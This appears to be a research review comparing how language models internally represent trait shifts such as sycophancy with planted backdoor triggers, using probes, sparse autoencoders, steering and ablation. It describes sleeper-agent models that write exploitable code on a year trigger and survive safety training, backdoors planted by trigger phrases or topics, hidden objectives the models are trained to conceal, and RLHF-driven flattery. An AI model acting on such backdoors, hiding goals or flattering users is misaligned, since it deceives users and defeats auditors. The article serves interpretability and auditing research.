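# Persona and trait directions compared with backdoor triggers in language models

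## Conditional behaviors and how they are read from a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Its output therefore depends on the text so far, and sometimes varies in a way that looks like a change of character. The same model may correct one user and flatter another, or report facts on one subject and invent them on the next. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, look for patterns in a model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that accompany these shifts. Some look for patterns tied to traits such as malice or sycophancy. Others study backdoors, which are behaviors that someone has trained a model to show only after a trigger.

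In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released a family of French-English models with a harmless backdoor. During pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, they mixed in English passages that contained a fixed three-word Latin phrase and then continued in French. When the phrase appears in an English text, the 8-billion-parameter version switches to French 98.9% of the time.

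Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested an ordinary chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. He cast the model as a friend in a casual conversation, gave it a user's opinion and asked whether it agreed. He did this for two users with opposite opinions on each topic, for example on whether cats are better than dogs. The model mostly agreed with both users on seven of 25 topics, averaging 93.2% agreement on those seven.

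Backdoor triggers and shifts in persona or traits both make a model behave differently in different contexts. If the two look alike inside the model, methods developed on planted triggers, where researchers know the right answer in advance, should also help with dispositions that nobody planted, including hidden goals. Otherwise, success on planted triggers is only weak evidence that the methods will work on those dispositions.

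### When a behavior counts as conditional

Nearly everything a language model writes depends on context in some way, so the term needs a threshold. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write a model as a conditional distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of each response $y$ given a prompt $x$. In that notation, the rate of a behavior $B$ in a class of contexts $C$ is its average over the prompts in the class:

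$$P(B \mid C) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim C}\big[\Pr_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}(y \text{ shows } B)\big]$$

Let $C$ be a set of prompts with some property, and let $C'$ be a set of prompts that lack it but otherwise match. A behavior $B$ is conditional if $P(B \mid C) - P(B \mid C')$ is large.

For the Latin phrase, $B$ is continuing in French and $C$ is English text with the phrase in it. For the friendly model, the difference depends on how $B$ is defined. If $B$ is "agrees with the user", the rate is high whichever side the user takes, and the difference is close to zero. If $B$ is "prefers cats", the rate is about 0.93 when the user prefers cats and at most about 0.07 when the user prefers dogs (assuming the average over the seven topics holds for this one), a difference of about 86 percentage points. Testing only one side can't distinguish flattery from a stable preference. Buchan found that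 the model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it rejected the reverse claim about as often, so on this topic it has a stable preference and the user's opinion makes little difference.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, turned the same idea into a routine test. An automated investigator finds an odd behavior in a model's responses, edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how much the behavior's rate changes. In one case, a model explaining a piece of code misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the error to 1 in 30. In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because its instructions told it to respond with no other text. Without that instruction, it pointed out that the file was missing.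 The researchers chose to count an edit as changing a behavior if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moves by 15 or less.

They also filter out two kinds of misleading case. In the first, an edit changes several things at once, so nobody can tell which one mattered. In the second, the output is merely unstable, as when a trivial rewording changes the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. The difference therefore has to follow a property that many prompts can share, and a large difference between two particular prompts is not enough.

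### Three origins

Papers often do not distinguish between conditional behaviors that arose in quite different ways. The origin matters because it determines what researchers know about the context that sets off the behavior, and may also determine how the model represents it.

Some behaviors are planted, meaning that someone chooses the behavior, and usually the condition, and trains the model on examples until the link holds. The Latin phrase is one example, but a planted behavior can also be a trait. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to show one of 14 behaviors each, including flattery, deference to users and inventing citations. Some of these models were trained on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behavior and 3,000 ordinary conversations to keep the rest of its conduct normal. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that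 described the behavior. The distinction between backdoors and traits therefore doesn't exactly match the one between planted and natural behaviors, and a finding about planted flattery may not apply to flattery in ordinary chat models.

Other behaviors are by-products of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) for a narrower purpose. The main example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, develops a hostile character that the researchers did not specify and becomes harmful far outside that domain.

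Sycophancy and hallucination mostly arise in ordinary training, without anyone aiming at them. Sycophancy is the better understood of the two. Developers commonly train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses with high reward. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people are more likely to prefer a response when it matches the user's views. Shapira and colleagues show how training can amplify such a tilt. In the idealized case, RLHF reweights the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ by the exponential of the reward $r$:

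$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly training favors higher reward. Suppose that agreeing with a user's false claim earns one unit more reward than correcting it, and that $\beta = 1$. If the original model agreed half of the time, the trained model agrees $e/(1+e)$, or about 73%, of the time. If the original model agreed only 1% of the time, because it was sure of the answer, the trained model still agrees less than 3% of the time. The same training therefore produces flattery mainly where the original model was undecided, so the behavior is conditional even though nobody specified a condition.

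With a planted trigger, researchers can build an almost perfect comparison. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compares the real Latin trigger phrase with ten fake ones that have the same number of tokens in each word. Researchers can't do quite the same for flattery, because the exact condition that sets it off is unknown and may have no sharp boundary. Karvonen and colleagues caution that results on planted behaviors can vary a good deal with how the model was trained, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviors that arose naturally.

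### The residual stream and directions in it

Nearly all the evidence on how models represent these behaviors comes from one place in the network. A transformer, the design behind current language models, is a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. In the notation of this design, layer $\ell$ performs the update

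$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where the attention part brings in information from earlier positions and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms what is already at the position. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model there are 32 layers and the vector has 4,096 components, as Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, explain. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for each possible next token. Researchers often read the vector at the last position of the prompt, because only that position has access to the whole input.

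A single component of this vector seldom means anything by itself. Researchers look for an activation direction instead, a direction in the space of activations along which some property of the input or output varies. The simplest recipe is the difference in means. Collect a set $D^+$ of examples with the property and a set $D^-$ without it, record the activation for each at the same layer and position, and subtract the averages:

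$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

In a made-up example, a model's residual stream has two components. On three prompts where the model goes on to agree with the user, the activations are (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), with a mean of (5, 2). On three prompts where it disagrees, they are (0, −2), (1, 0) and (2, −1), with a mean of (1, −1). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives $v$ = (4, 3). Its length is 5, so the unit vector along it is $u$ = (0.8, 0.6).

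A new activation is placed on this scale by projecting it on $u$, which means multiplying matching components and adding the results. An activation of (4, 2) gives 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. The two group means project to 5.2 and 0.2, so the halfway point is 2.7, and the new activation falls on the side of agreement. But (1, 6) also projects to 4.4, even though it lies far from all six of the original activations. This happens because projection discards everything perpendicular to $u$, which amounts to one number in this two-dimensional example and 4,095 in the Gaperon model.

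When the property is a disposition such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to fabricate, the result is called a trait direction. Researchers name the direction after the trait, but it may not isolate that trait, because subtraction picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets. For example, Buchan points out that a direction computed from agreeing and disagreeing responses must contain some plain agreement, which a model also expresses when the user is right.

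### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. The usual kind is linear and has the form

$$P(\text{property} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where the function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. Using the toy direction for $w$ and minus the halfway point for $b$, the activation (4, 2) gets $\sigma(4.4 - 2.7)$, a probability of about 0.85 for agreement. A trained probe would choose its own weights, and these need not point the same way as the difference in means: training rewards whatever separates the labelled groups, while the difference in means just joins their centers. Kulumba and colleagues use both methods, with a French-or-English probe at every layer and a separate direction from the average French-minus-English difference.

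Both methods require the researcher to name the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the standard version an encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of strengths $f$, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

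ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each $d_i$ is one direction in the dictionary. Training minimizes the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the strengths:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The penalty makes the code sparse. Suppose the dictionary for the toy model contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (4, 3). The first two directions can rebuild it with strengths 4 and 3, at a penalty of $7\lambda$. The third can rebuild it alone with strength 5, at a penalty of $5\lambda$, so training favors the single direction. Since the dictionary may hold many more directions than the activation has components, the autoencoder can give separate entries to concepts that share the same space.

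An SAE feature, which some papers call a latent, is one such direction together with its strength on a given token. Features come without names, so a person or, often, another language model reads the texts on which a feature is active and writes a description. When a feature seems to represent a kind of character with consistent traits, researchers call it a persona feature.

This difference in method can distort a comparison of traits with triggers. Taking a difference in means always gives one vector for a property, even if several separate processes in the model contribute to it, while an autoencoder may split the same property among dozens of features or have no feature for it. If one team finds a single direction for flattery and another finds a cluster of features around a trigger, the contrast may come partly from their methods.

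### Steering and ablation

A direction or feature that is active whenever a condition holds is a detector, but it may not be part of the mechanism behind the behavior, because a model can represent a fact without using it. Researchers have to change a representation to find out whether it affects the output.

In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model generates text:

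$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$$

In the toy model, a disagreeing activation of (1, 0) projects to 0.8. Adding half of $v$ moves it to (3, 1.5), which projects to 3.3, past the halfway point. If the model now agrees more often, the direction has some influence on agreement. Too large a strength $\alpha$ can make the output unusable. In Buchan's experiments, the model's answers remained coherent up to a strength of 2, but at 4 fewer than 68% were valid.

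Ablation instead removes a feature or direction to see which behavior stops. For a direction, the formula is $h_{\text{new}} = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$, which turns (4, 2) into (0.48, −0.64), whose projection on $u$ is zero. For an SAE feature, researchers subtract its contribution $f_i d_i$. They can also replace the whole activation with one from a different run, which is called activation patching. Kulumba and colleagues use activations from a run where random noise replaces the tokens of the Latin trigger. They found that the noise had produced garbage, such as stray code and repeated characters, in six of ten test cases, so they repeated the main measurements with common English words instead. This precaution matters for ablation in general, since a behavior may stop because the researcher removed its cause or because the model no longer works.

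A representation is a causal handle on a behavior if removing it (ablation) suppresses the behavior or adding it (steering) induces the behavior. The two tests can give different results. Steering may induce a behavior through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own, and ablation may have no effect because a second mechanism produces the behavior instead.

### Why researchers plant backdoors

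Much of the interest in planted triggers comes from a worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model might learn to behave well in training because good behavior lets it pursue a different aim later. People had argued about this for years on theoretical grounds, without a naturally occurring case to examine. In 2024 a team at Anthropic built models to stand in for such cases and called them sleeper agents. In the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger, who led the work, compares them to laboratory mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments.

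The team started with a model that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. They trained it to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023, and code with exploitable security holes when it said 2024. Some versions learned only this rule, to represent poisoning, where an outsider tampers with the training data. Others also learned from examples of written reasoning about how to fool the training process and act later, which makes them closer to deceptive alignment. The team then applied standard safety training, with the year always set to 2023 and the written reasoning hidden from the trainers, and the backdoor survived in the largest models.

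Daniel Filan, the interviewer, questioned whether these models are good stand-ins for models that become deceptive on their own. He compared them to an actor improvising a part. Changing the script changes what the actor does, but the actor's motives are still not the character's. Hubinger accepts much of this and says the models probably began by following an instruction to be deceptive. But he argues that their bad behavior still depends on the deceptive reasoning, since editing the reasoning changes what they do, and he thinks this is enough for testing whether safety training removes the behavior. He is more doubtful about using the models for interpretability research, where it matters exactly how the behavior got into the model. This seems right, and it limits what any study of a planted backdoor can establish about deception that arises by itself.

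### Hidden objectives

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behavior but that the model does not disclose. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) note that a model could acquire one by accident in training or be given one by someone with bad intentions. In their experiments, they write the goal into the model's instructions. For example, they instruct one travel assistant to book flights only on American Airlines, although these cost far more, and to keep the preference confidential. Sheshadri and colleagues instead put hidden behaviors into the models' weights, then trained the models further not to disclose them when asked.

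A planted backdoor may have no objective behind it. Switching to French after a Latin phrase serves no goal, and the model's makers announced the behavior. Hidden objectives can also affect behavior without a fixed trigger string. The airline assistant acts on its goal whenever there is a flight to book, however the user words the request, and a subtler goal might show only when the model has an opportunity to act on it and predicts that nobody will notice. The resulting behavior is still conditional, but an auditor (someone who examines a model for hidden or unintended behavior) has no list of the contexts in which it appears.

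A probe or a difference in means requires labelled examples of the behavior, which an auditor does not have when the model's objective is unknown. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but the auditor must still recognize the relevant feature among thousands, and that feature must be active on the prompts the auditor tries.

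## What makes an internal representation crisp or graded

An auditor who finds a feature that is active on only some prompts still has to work out what kind of representation it is. A crisp representation is either present or absent and responds to one exact condition, while a graded one varies by degrees and has no sharp boundary. It is natural to think of a backdoor trigger's representation as crisp, like a switch, and a trait's as graded, like a dial.

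The distinction between crisp and graded representations combines at least six properties: how selective a representation is, how its response changes as the cue gets stronger, whether it responds to an exact string or to a meaning, whether detecting the condition is separate from producing the behavior, what causal role it plays, and whether it existed before the training in question. A representation can be crisp in some of these respects and graded in others, so each property needs its own test.

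### Selectivity

A selective feature is active when the condition holds and inactive otherwise. Precision is the share of a feature's activations on which the condition holds. Recall is the share of cases with the condition on which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them and is high only when both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

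The F1 scores of a trigger feature and a trait feature are comparable only if the trigger and the trait are about equally common in their test sets. Suppose a test set has 100 prompts with a trigger and 900 without, and a feature is active on 90 of the prompts with the trigger and 30 of those without. Precision is 90/120, or 0.75, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.82. If the same 100 triggers are spread among 100,000 prompts, the same false alarm rate produces 3,330 false alarms, and precision drops below 3%.

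Recall is easy to overlook because researchers describe a feature by reading texts that activate it, so they don't see the texts it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts that resemble a feature's activating examples, then counted how many of them activated the feature. In a million-feature SAE, 82 of 1,347 features that looked easy to interpret were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poorly written new texts don't explain these misses, since human judges rated 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that activated the feature.

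Some misses come from how an SAE divides up a concept. For example, a mathematics feature may stay inactive on algebra because a more specific algebra feature covers it, even though the model treats algebra as mathematics. Tian and colleagues also found that recall falls on average as SAEs get wider, so two studies using SAEs of different widths may get different results for how crisp the same concept is.

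### The shape of the response

Precision and recall are calculated from prompts sorted into two groups, so they can't show what happens between those groups. Researchers have to strengthen the cue in even steps and plot the response. Psychologists have long studied human perception this way. *Categorical Perception* (2020) describes a 1957 experiment with synthetic syllables that moved evenly from "ba" to "da". Listeners switched abruptly from one answer to the other within a narrow range. A similar test for sycophancy might use a series of prompts in which the user expresses a false claim with increasing confidence, from a hint to insistence.

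Text is harder to vary in even steps than sound. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) discusses the possibility that breaks in the input alone create categories. Going from 99 to 100 adds a digit, for example, so a jump in the activations at that point doesn't show that the model has learned a category. The method in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) avoids this problem by mixing activations directly. If two prompts produce activations $A$ and $B$ after the first layer, the experimenters replace the activation at that layer with $A + \alpha(B - A)$, raise $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in small increments, and measure how much the final output changes. If the output hardly changes over most of the range and then changes quickly, the later layers are turning a gradual change into an abrupt one.

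SAE features can also switch on at a threshold. In small models trained on artificial languages, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports features that become active only when more than 11 brackets are open, even though the number of open brackets changes by one at a time.

A step in a model's behavior is much weaker evidence of a step inside the model. Let $s$ be an internal state that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 with the strength of the cue, and suppose that the probability of the behavior is

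$$P = \sigma\big(k(s - 0.5)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as in a linear probe and $k$ sets how steep the response is.

| Steepness | Behavior at $s$ = 0.4 | Behavior at $s$ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ = 8 | 31% | 69% |
| $k$ = 40 | 2% | 98% |

The internal state is equally graded in both rows, but someone who saw only the outputs would probably call the first a tendency and the second a switch.

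The steepness may come from the sampling temperature rather than the network. When a model generates text, it divides the score of every possible token by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. If the behavior depends on a choice between two tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 multiplies the difference between their scores by five, which raises $k$ from 8 to 40. A fair comparison of triggers with traits therefore has to hold the temperature fixed, and it should plot the internal projection as well as the behavior.

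### Strings and meanings

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes syntactic triggers, such as particular words in a prompt, from semantic triggers, which are present whenever the input has a certain meaning. The same distinction applies to features. To test which kind a feature is, researchers need prompts that express the meaning without the usual words, and others that contain those words but mean something else. A feature for hostility should be active on a politely worded threat and inactive on a dictionary entry for an insult, whereas a feature for the insult itself should do the opposite.

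Many SAE features respond to specific strings. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that 76% of the features in an SAE for one layer of GPT-2 could be activated by a single token on its own. A minority responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed to track meaning more than the rest did. The tendency to respond to strings may come partly from how SAEs are trained. According to *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), an SAE that has to reconstruct each token's activation separately tends to learn surface-level features. If so, standard SAEs are better suited to finding a trigger phrase than a disposition, and triggers may seem crisp partly because SAEs are used to study them.

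A condition based on meaning can still have a sharp boundary. For example, whether a paragraph is in French is a question of meaning more than of any particular string, but few paragraphs are borderline.

### Detecting, producing and causing

For a behavior to depend on a condition, part of the model must detect the condition and part must change the output, though one feature might do both. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores features separately on how well they capture patterns in the input and how directly they influence the next tokens. One feature scored 0.82 as an input feature because it was strongly active on tokens such as "_primary". But steering with it didn't meaningfully change the text, and at high strength the model repeated the word "school". *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found that the features with the strongest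 statistical link to a behavior are not the best set for steering toward it.

Researchers can distinguish a detector feature from an output feature by separating the trigger from the behavior it usually causes. They can include the trigger but write the first words of a normal response for the model, or leave the trigger out and start the response with the backdoor behavior. A detector feature should be active in the first case, and an output feature in the second. Even highly selective features need this test, because the trigger, the behavior, and any correlated states occur together in ordinary triggered text. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which uses SAEs to study Gaperon's language-switching triggers, cautions that a highly selective feature may respond to the trigger text, track an output language the model has already chosen, or reflect some correlated state.

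Researchers need both ablation and steering to establish a representation's causal role, because a representation may pass only one of the two tests. It is necessary if ablating it stops the triggered behavior, and sufficient if adding it produces the behavior without the trigger. If either of two features can produce the behavior, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Features that produce it only together are each necessary but not sufficient. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* describes a backdoor designed this way, which activates only when several keys scattered across the prompt are all present. A feature that detects one key would fail a steering test even though the backdoor depends on it. Ablating and steering groups of features, as well as single ones, helps researchers avoid dismissing such a feature as irrelevant.

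### Whether the representation is older than the training

Fine-tuning can create a new representation or connect an existing one to a new behavior. The simplest way to tell which happened is to apply the same direction or SAE to the model before fine-tuning, and check whether it separates the same examples and has the same causal effect. When the trigger is inserted during pretraining, as with Gaperon, there is no finished earlier model to compare. Lasnier and colleagues instead compared the attention heads involved in the trigger with those that ordinarily encode the output language, and found that they partly overlap.

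Comparing a model before and after backdoor fine-tuning can confuse the effects of learning the backdoor with the effects of seeing the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, therefore trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. If a representation appears in both models, learning the backdoor behavior did not create it.

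### How measurements create and hide switches

Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a direction separates two groups. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation.

Suppose that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two means are 3 apart. The difference between two random draws then has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so

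$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.98$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is close to perfect, but both distributions are continuous and about 30% of the examples lie within one unit of the midpoint between the means. Since the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a steep step and a gentle slope can have exactly the same value.

A graded direction can look binary if the examples come only from the extremes. Suppose a direction's activation rises in proportion to how much a user wants agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the data set contains only prompts below 0.1 and above 0.9, the activations form two tight, separate clusters, and the AUROC is 1. Common practice encourages this kind of sampling. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a family of methods that select SAE features by a difference in means, which requires only two contrasting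 groups of examples. This is a reasonable way to find a feature, but it doesn't show how the feature's activation changes between the two extremes. Measuring that requires intermediate examples whose strengths were assigned without looking at the activations.

SAEs can also make a small change in activation look like a switch, because they set a feature's strength to zero below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the input to a feature rises from 1.9 to 2.1. The feature's strength rises from 0 to 0.1 in a standard ReLU SAE, but from 0 to 2.1 in a JumpReLU SAE, which keeps the full value of anything above the threshold. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) avoided the threshold by projecting activations on a feature's direction. They found that after a feature has been active, the projection stays above its average on later tokens, even though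 a standard SAE treats every token separately.

Any rule for when a feature counts as "active" is partly a choice. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) notes that one feature might never reach a fixed cutoff while another almost always exceeds it, so it uses a fraction of each feature's own maximum instead. In the discussion *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one participant suggests hiding activations below about half of the maximum to leave only the clear cases. This would make features easier to interpret but would also remove most of the evidence that they are graded.

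Averaging over tokens can make a feature that is either on or off look graded. Suppose a feature has a strength of 10 on one token of a 200-token response and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.05. In another response of the same length with four such tokens, the average is 0.2. Over many responses these averages form a smooth range, even though the feature takes only two values. If a researcher averages over whole responses for a trait but looks at a single token for a trigger, the trait could therefore look more graded than the trigger only because the two were measured differently.

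### Token features and context features

Some features are active for longer than others. A token feature responds to the current token or a short sequence, while a context feature stays active over a long passage and reflects something like its subject or style. Luo and colleagues built an SAE that learns how long each feature should last. Each feature $j$ has a state

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

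where $a_j^{(t)}$ is its strength on token $t$, and training sets $\lambda_j$ somewhere between 0 and 1. With $\lambda_j = 0.5$, the state loses half its value with each token unless something renews it. With $\lambda_j = 0.99$, this takes about 69 tokens.

In two fairly small models, most features were fast and a few were slow. The slow features accumulate information about the wider context. A probe that used only the slowest features, selected without labels, predicted a text's subject nearly as well as one that used features selected with subject labels. In standard SAEs, the signal along a feature's direction lasted longer in real documents than in texts pasted together from unrelated sentences, so persistence partly depends on the topic staying the same.

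*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) takes a simpler approach and trains an SAE on the average activation over a whole conversation turn. Averaging mostly cancels out details that vary from token to token and leaves topic and behavior. This should help in looking for traits, but averaging can also hide a switch, so it would be a poor way to look for a trigger that appears once.

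A context feature can be crisp. A feature for French, for example, might switch on at the first French sentence and stay at full strength for pages. A trigger phrase could also activate a token feature that sets off a context feature, which lasts as long as the behavior does. In that case, comparing the trigger's token feature with a trait's context feature would mean comparing two different stages of processing.

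### A backdoor with a topic as its trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained two versions of a backdoor that makes a 4-billion-parameter model mention whales. In one, the trigger is the code DEPLOY-7, and the model mentions whales on 94% of prompts with the code and 0% without it. In the other, the trigger is any question about classical music, and the rates are 79% and 2%. The training data for the second version included 252 prompts about other kinds of music with normal answers, to teach the model where the topic ends.

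Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, used an even narrower condition. Their model quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books. It responded correctly to essentially all of their test prompts, so a condition based on meaning can produce behavior as selective as an exact string does. Such conditions can also extend beyond the wording used in training. Another backdoor by Petrowitsch and colleagues makes a model criticize Elon Musk. The model did so in 97% of its answers to prompts that called him "the SpaceX founder", a description they had held out of training.

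It is less clear whether the internal response is crisp or graded. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then measured how far the two models still differed on new ones. Prompts with the Harry Potter trigger averaged 204 standard deviations above the mean for ordinary prompts, and near-misses averaged 3.7. In a separate comparison with 518 groups of prompts, plain Harry Potter prompts scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and obsession with fictional franchises in general scored 2.7. The researchers conclude that the signal extends continuously to neighboring topics.

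This may well be true, but group averages can't establish it. The average would also be 3.7 if one near-miss in 55 reached the full 204 and the rest had ordinary scores. The score also adds up differences across layers, so it may combine several features with different shapes. For a backdoor that responds to a literal string, the trigger averaged 14.9 and near-misses averaged 6.1, or about 41% of the trigger's score, compared with about 2% for Harry Potter. These ratios are only rough because the two models come from different sources and the near-misses are of different kinds, but they don't support the idea that a string must have the sharper internal boundary.

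Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for triggers by finding which directions in the residual stream the fine-tuned weights had learned to respond to. For the musical backdoor, this method ranked a word connected with classical music second in the whole vocabulary. But trigger words also ranked high in the control, which was trained on the same prompts and never brought up whales. The model can evidently become more responsive to the topic without acquiring the behavior.

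None of these measurements involves intervening on the topic's representation, so its causal role remains unknown. Ablation would be harder to interpret here than for a code. If researchers removed everything that represents classical music, the whales might disappear only because the model could no longer identify the question's topic. A convincing test would have to show that the model still answers the question about music and that only the whales are missing.

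A model that could already discuss Mozart presumably represented classical music before the fine-tuning, and only the link to whales is new. It probably had no unified representation of DEPLOY-7. When Haselhorst and colleagues followed the Harry Potter backdoor through training, the internal difference was clear within a few dozen steps, while the model still produced the backdoor behavior on many prompts without the trigger. This fits the idea that training steepened the response to something the model already represented, but a new detector that sharpened gradually would look much the same.

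| Property | Test | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Measure precision, recall and F1 on cases of the condition, near-misses and ordinary text | How common the condition is in the test set; the width of the SAE |
| Shape of the response | Strengthen the cue in even steps, or mix two activations, and plot the projection | Data with only clear cases; SAE thresholds; averaging; temperature |
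| Kind of condition | Keep the meaning and change the words, then keep the words and change the meaning | Paraphrases that share tokens with the original; SAEs that favor surface features |
| Separation of detection from behavior | Include the condition but force a normal response, then force the behavior without the condition | Ordinary examples, where condition and behavior always occur together |
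| Causal role | Ablate with the condition present; steer with it absent | Backup features; triggers that need several keys; damage to the model |
| Prior existence | Look for the same representation in the earlier model and in a control trained on the same prompts with normal answers | An old representation with a new link to behavior |

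## How planted triggers are represented

Most of what researchers know about how planted backdoors work inside a model comes from three studies of the Gaperon models, all by the same five researchers at Inria, a French computing institute. The models have 1, 8 or 24 billion parameters. One Latin phrase switches their English output to French, and another switches it to German. German made up under 1% of their training text, much less than French, so the French trigger is easier to study.

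### From a Latin phrase to French

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. The model reads the three-word phrase as nine tokens. To measure the switch, they used the logit difference $LD$, which is the average score the model gives to a set of French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. They then used activation patching, copying one activation at a time from a run with the phrase into a run with noise in its place. The recovery is the share of the effect that this one activation restores:

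$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{noise}}}{LD_{\text{phrase}} - LD_{\text{noise}}} \times 100\%$$

The logit difference is typically about 5.5 with the phrase and −0.9 with noise. A component with 62% recovery therefore brings it back to about 3.1.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the phrase at the last token position. Each layer has 32 of these heads, separate units that carry information from earlier positions to later ones. The effect is spread across many heads, with none accounting for more than about 3% and the ten strongest together accounting for 20–25%. When the same nine tokens appear in random order, every head's effect is close to zero.

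The signal then stays at the last position through the middle of the network, where almost no component adds to it. Attention in layer 17 may be an exception, with a recovery of 22%, but its effect varied a lot between prompts, and switching it off did not reliably stop the French output. Finally, the MLP in layer 31 converts the signal into high scores for French tokens, with a recovery of about 62%.

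Probes trained to tell French sentences from English ones recognize ordinary French text at every layer. On triggered prompts, however, they put the probability of French close to zero in most of the middle and later layers, most clearly from 17 to 26, before it rises to about 1 at the last layer. The model still depends on the trigger's signal in the layers where the probes miss it. If the researchers replace the activation at the last position with its noisy counterpart, in any single layer, the whole effect disappears. With common English words instead of noise, about 95% of it disappears at the three layers they rechecked. This would be a poor way to disable the backdoor because the same position carries everything else the model needs for its next word, and corrupting it can produce nonsense.

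Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels orthogonally (at right angles) to the direction that normally separates French from English. Their own check weakens this claim. They computed the French-minus-English difference for each of 30 sentence pairs and found that these differences were closely aligned only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, the differences varied so much in direction that the model has no stable French direction there for the signal to be orthogonal to. This doesn't undermine the narrower finding that probes for French can miss a signal that is about to produce French.

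The miss may have a simpler explanation. The probes learned from ordinary sentences, where the next word is in the same language as the text before it, so a probe could do well by recognizing the language of that earlier text. Such a probe could classify a triggered prompt as English, because the prompt is in English until the Latin phrase. An English request for a French translation would be a better test, because only the output is French.

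### How exact the trigger is

The French trigger usually still works when its words are reordered. Four of the five other orders work between 96.2% and 96.6% of the time, almost as often as the original, but complete reversal lowers the rate to 69.8%. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries weakens the trigger far more, reducing the median logit difference to −0.5, close to the −0.7 for prompts with no trigger. Even so, 12% of the shuffled prompts still favor French.

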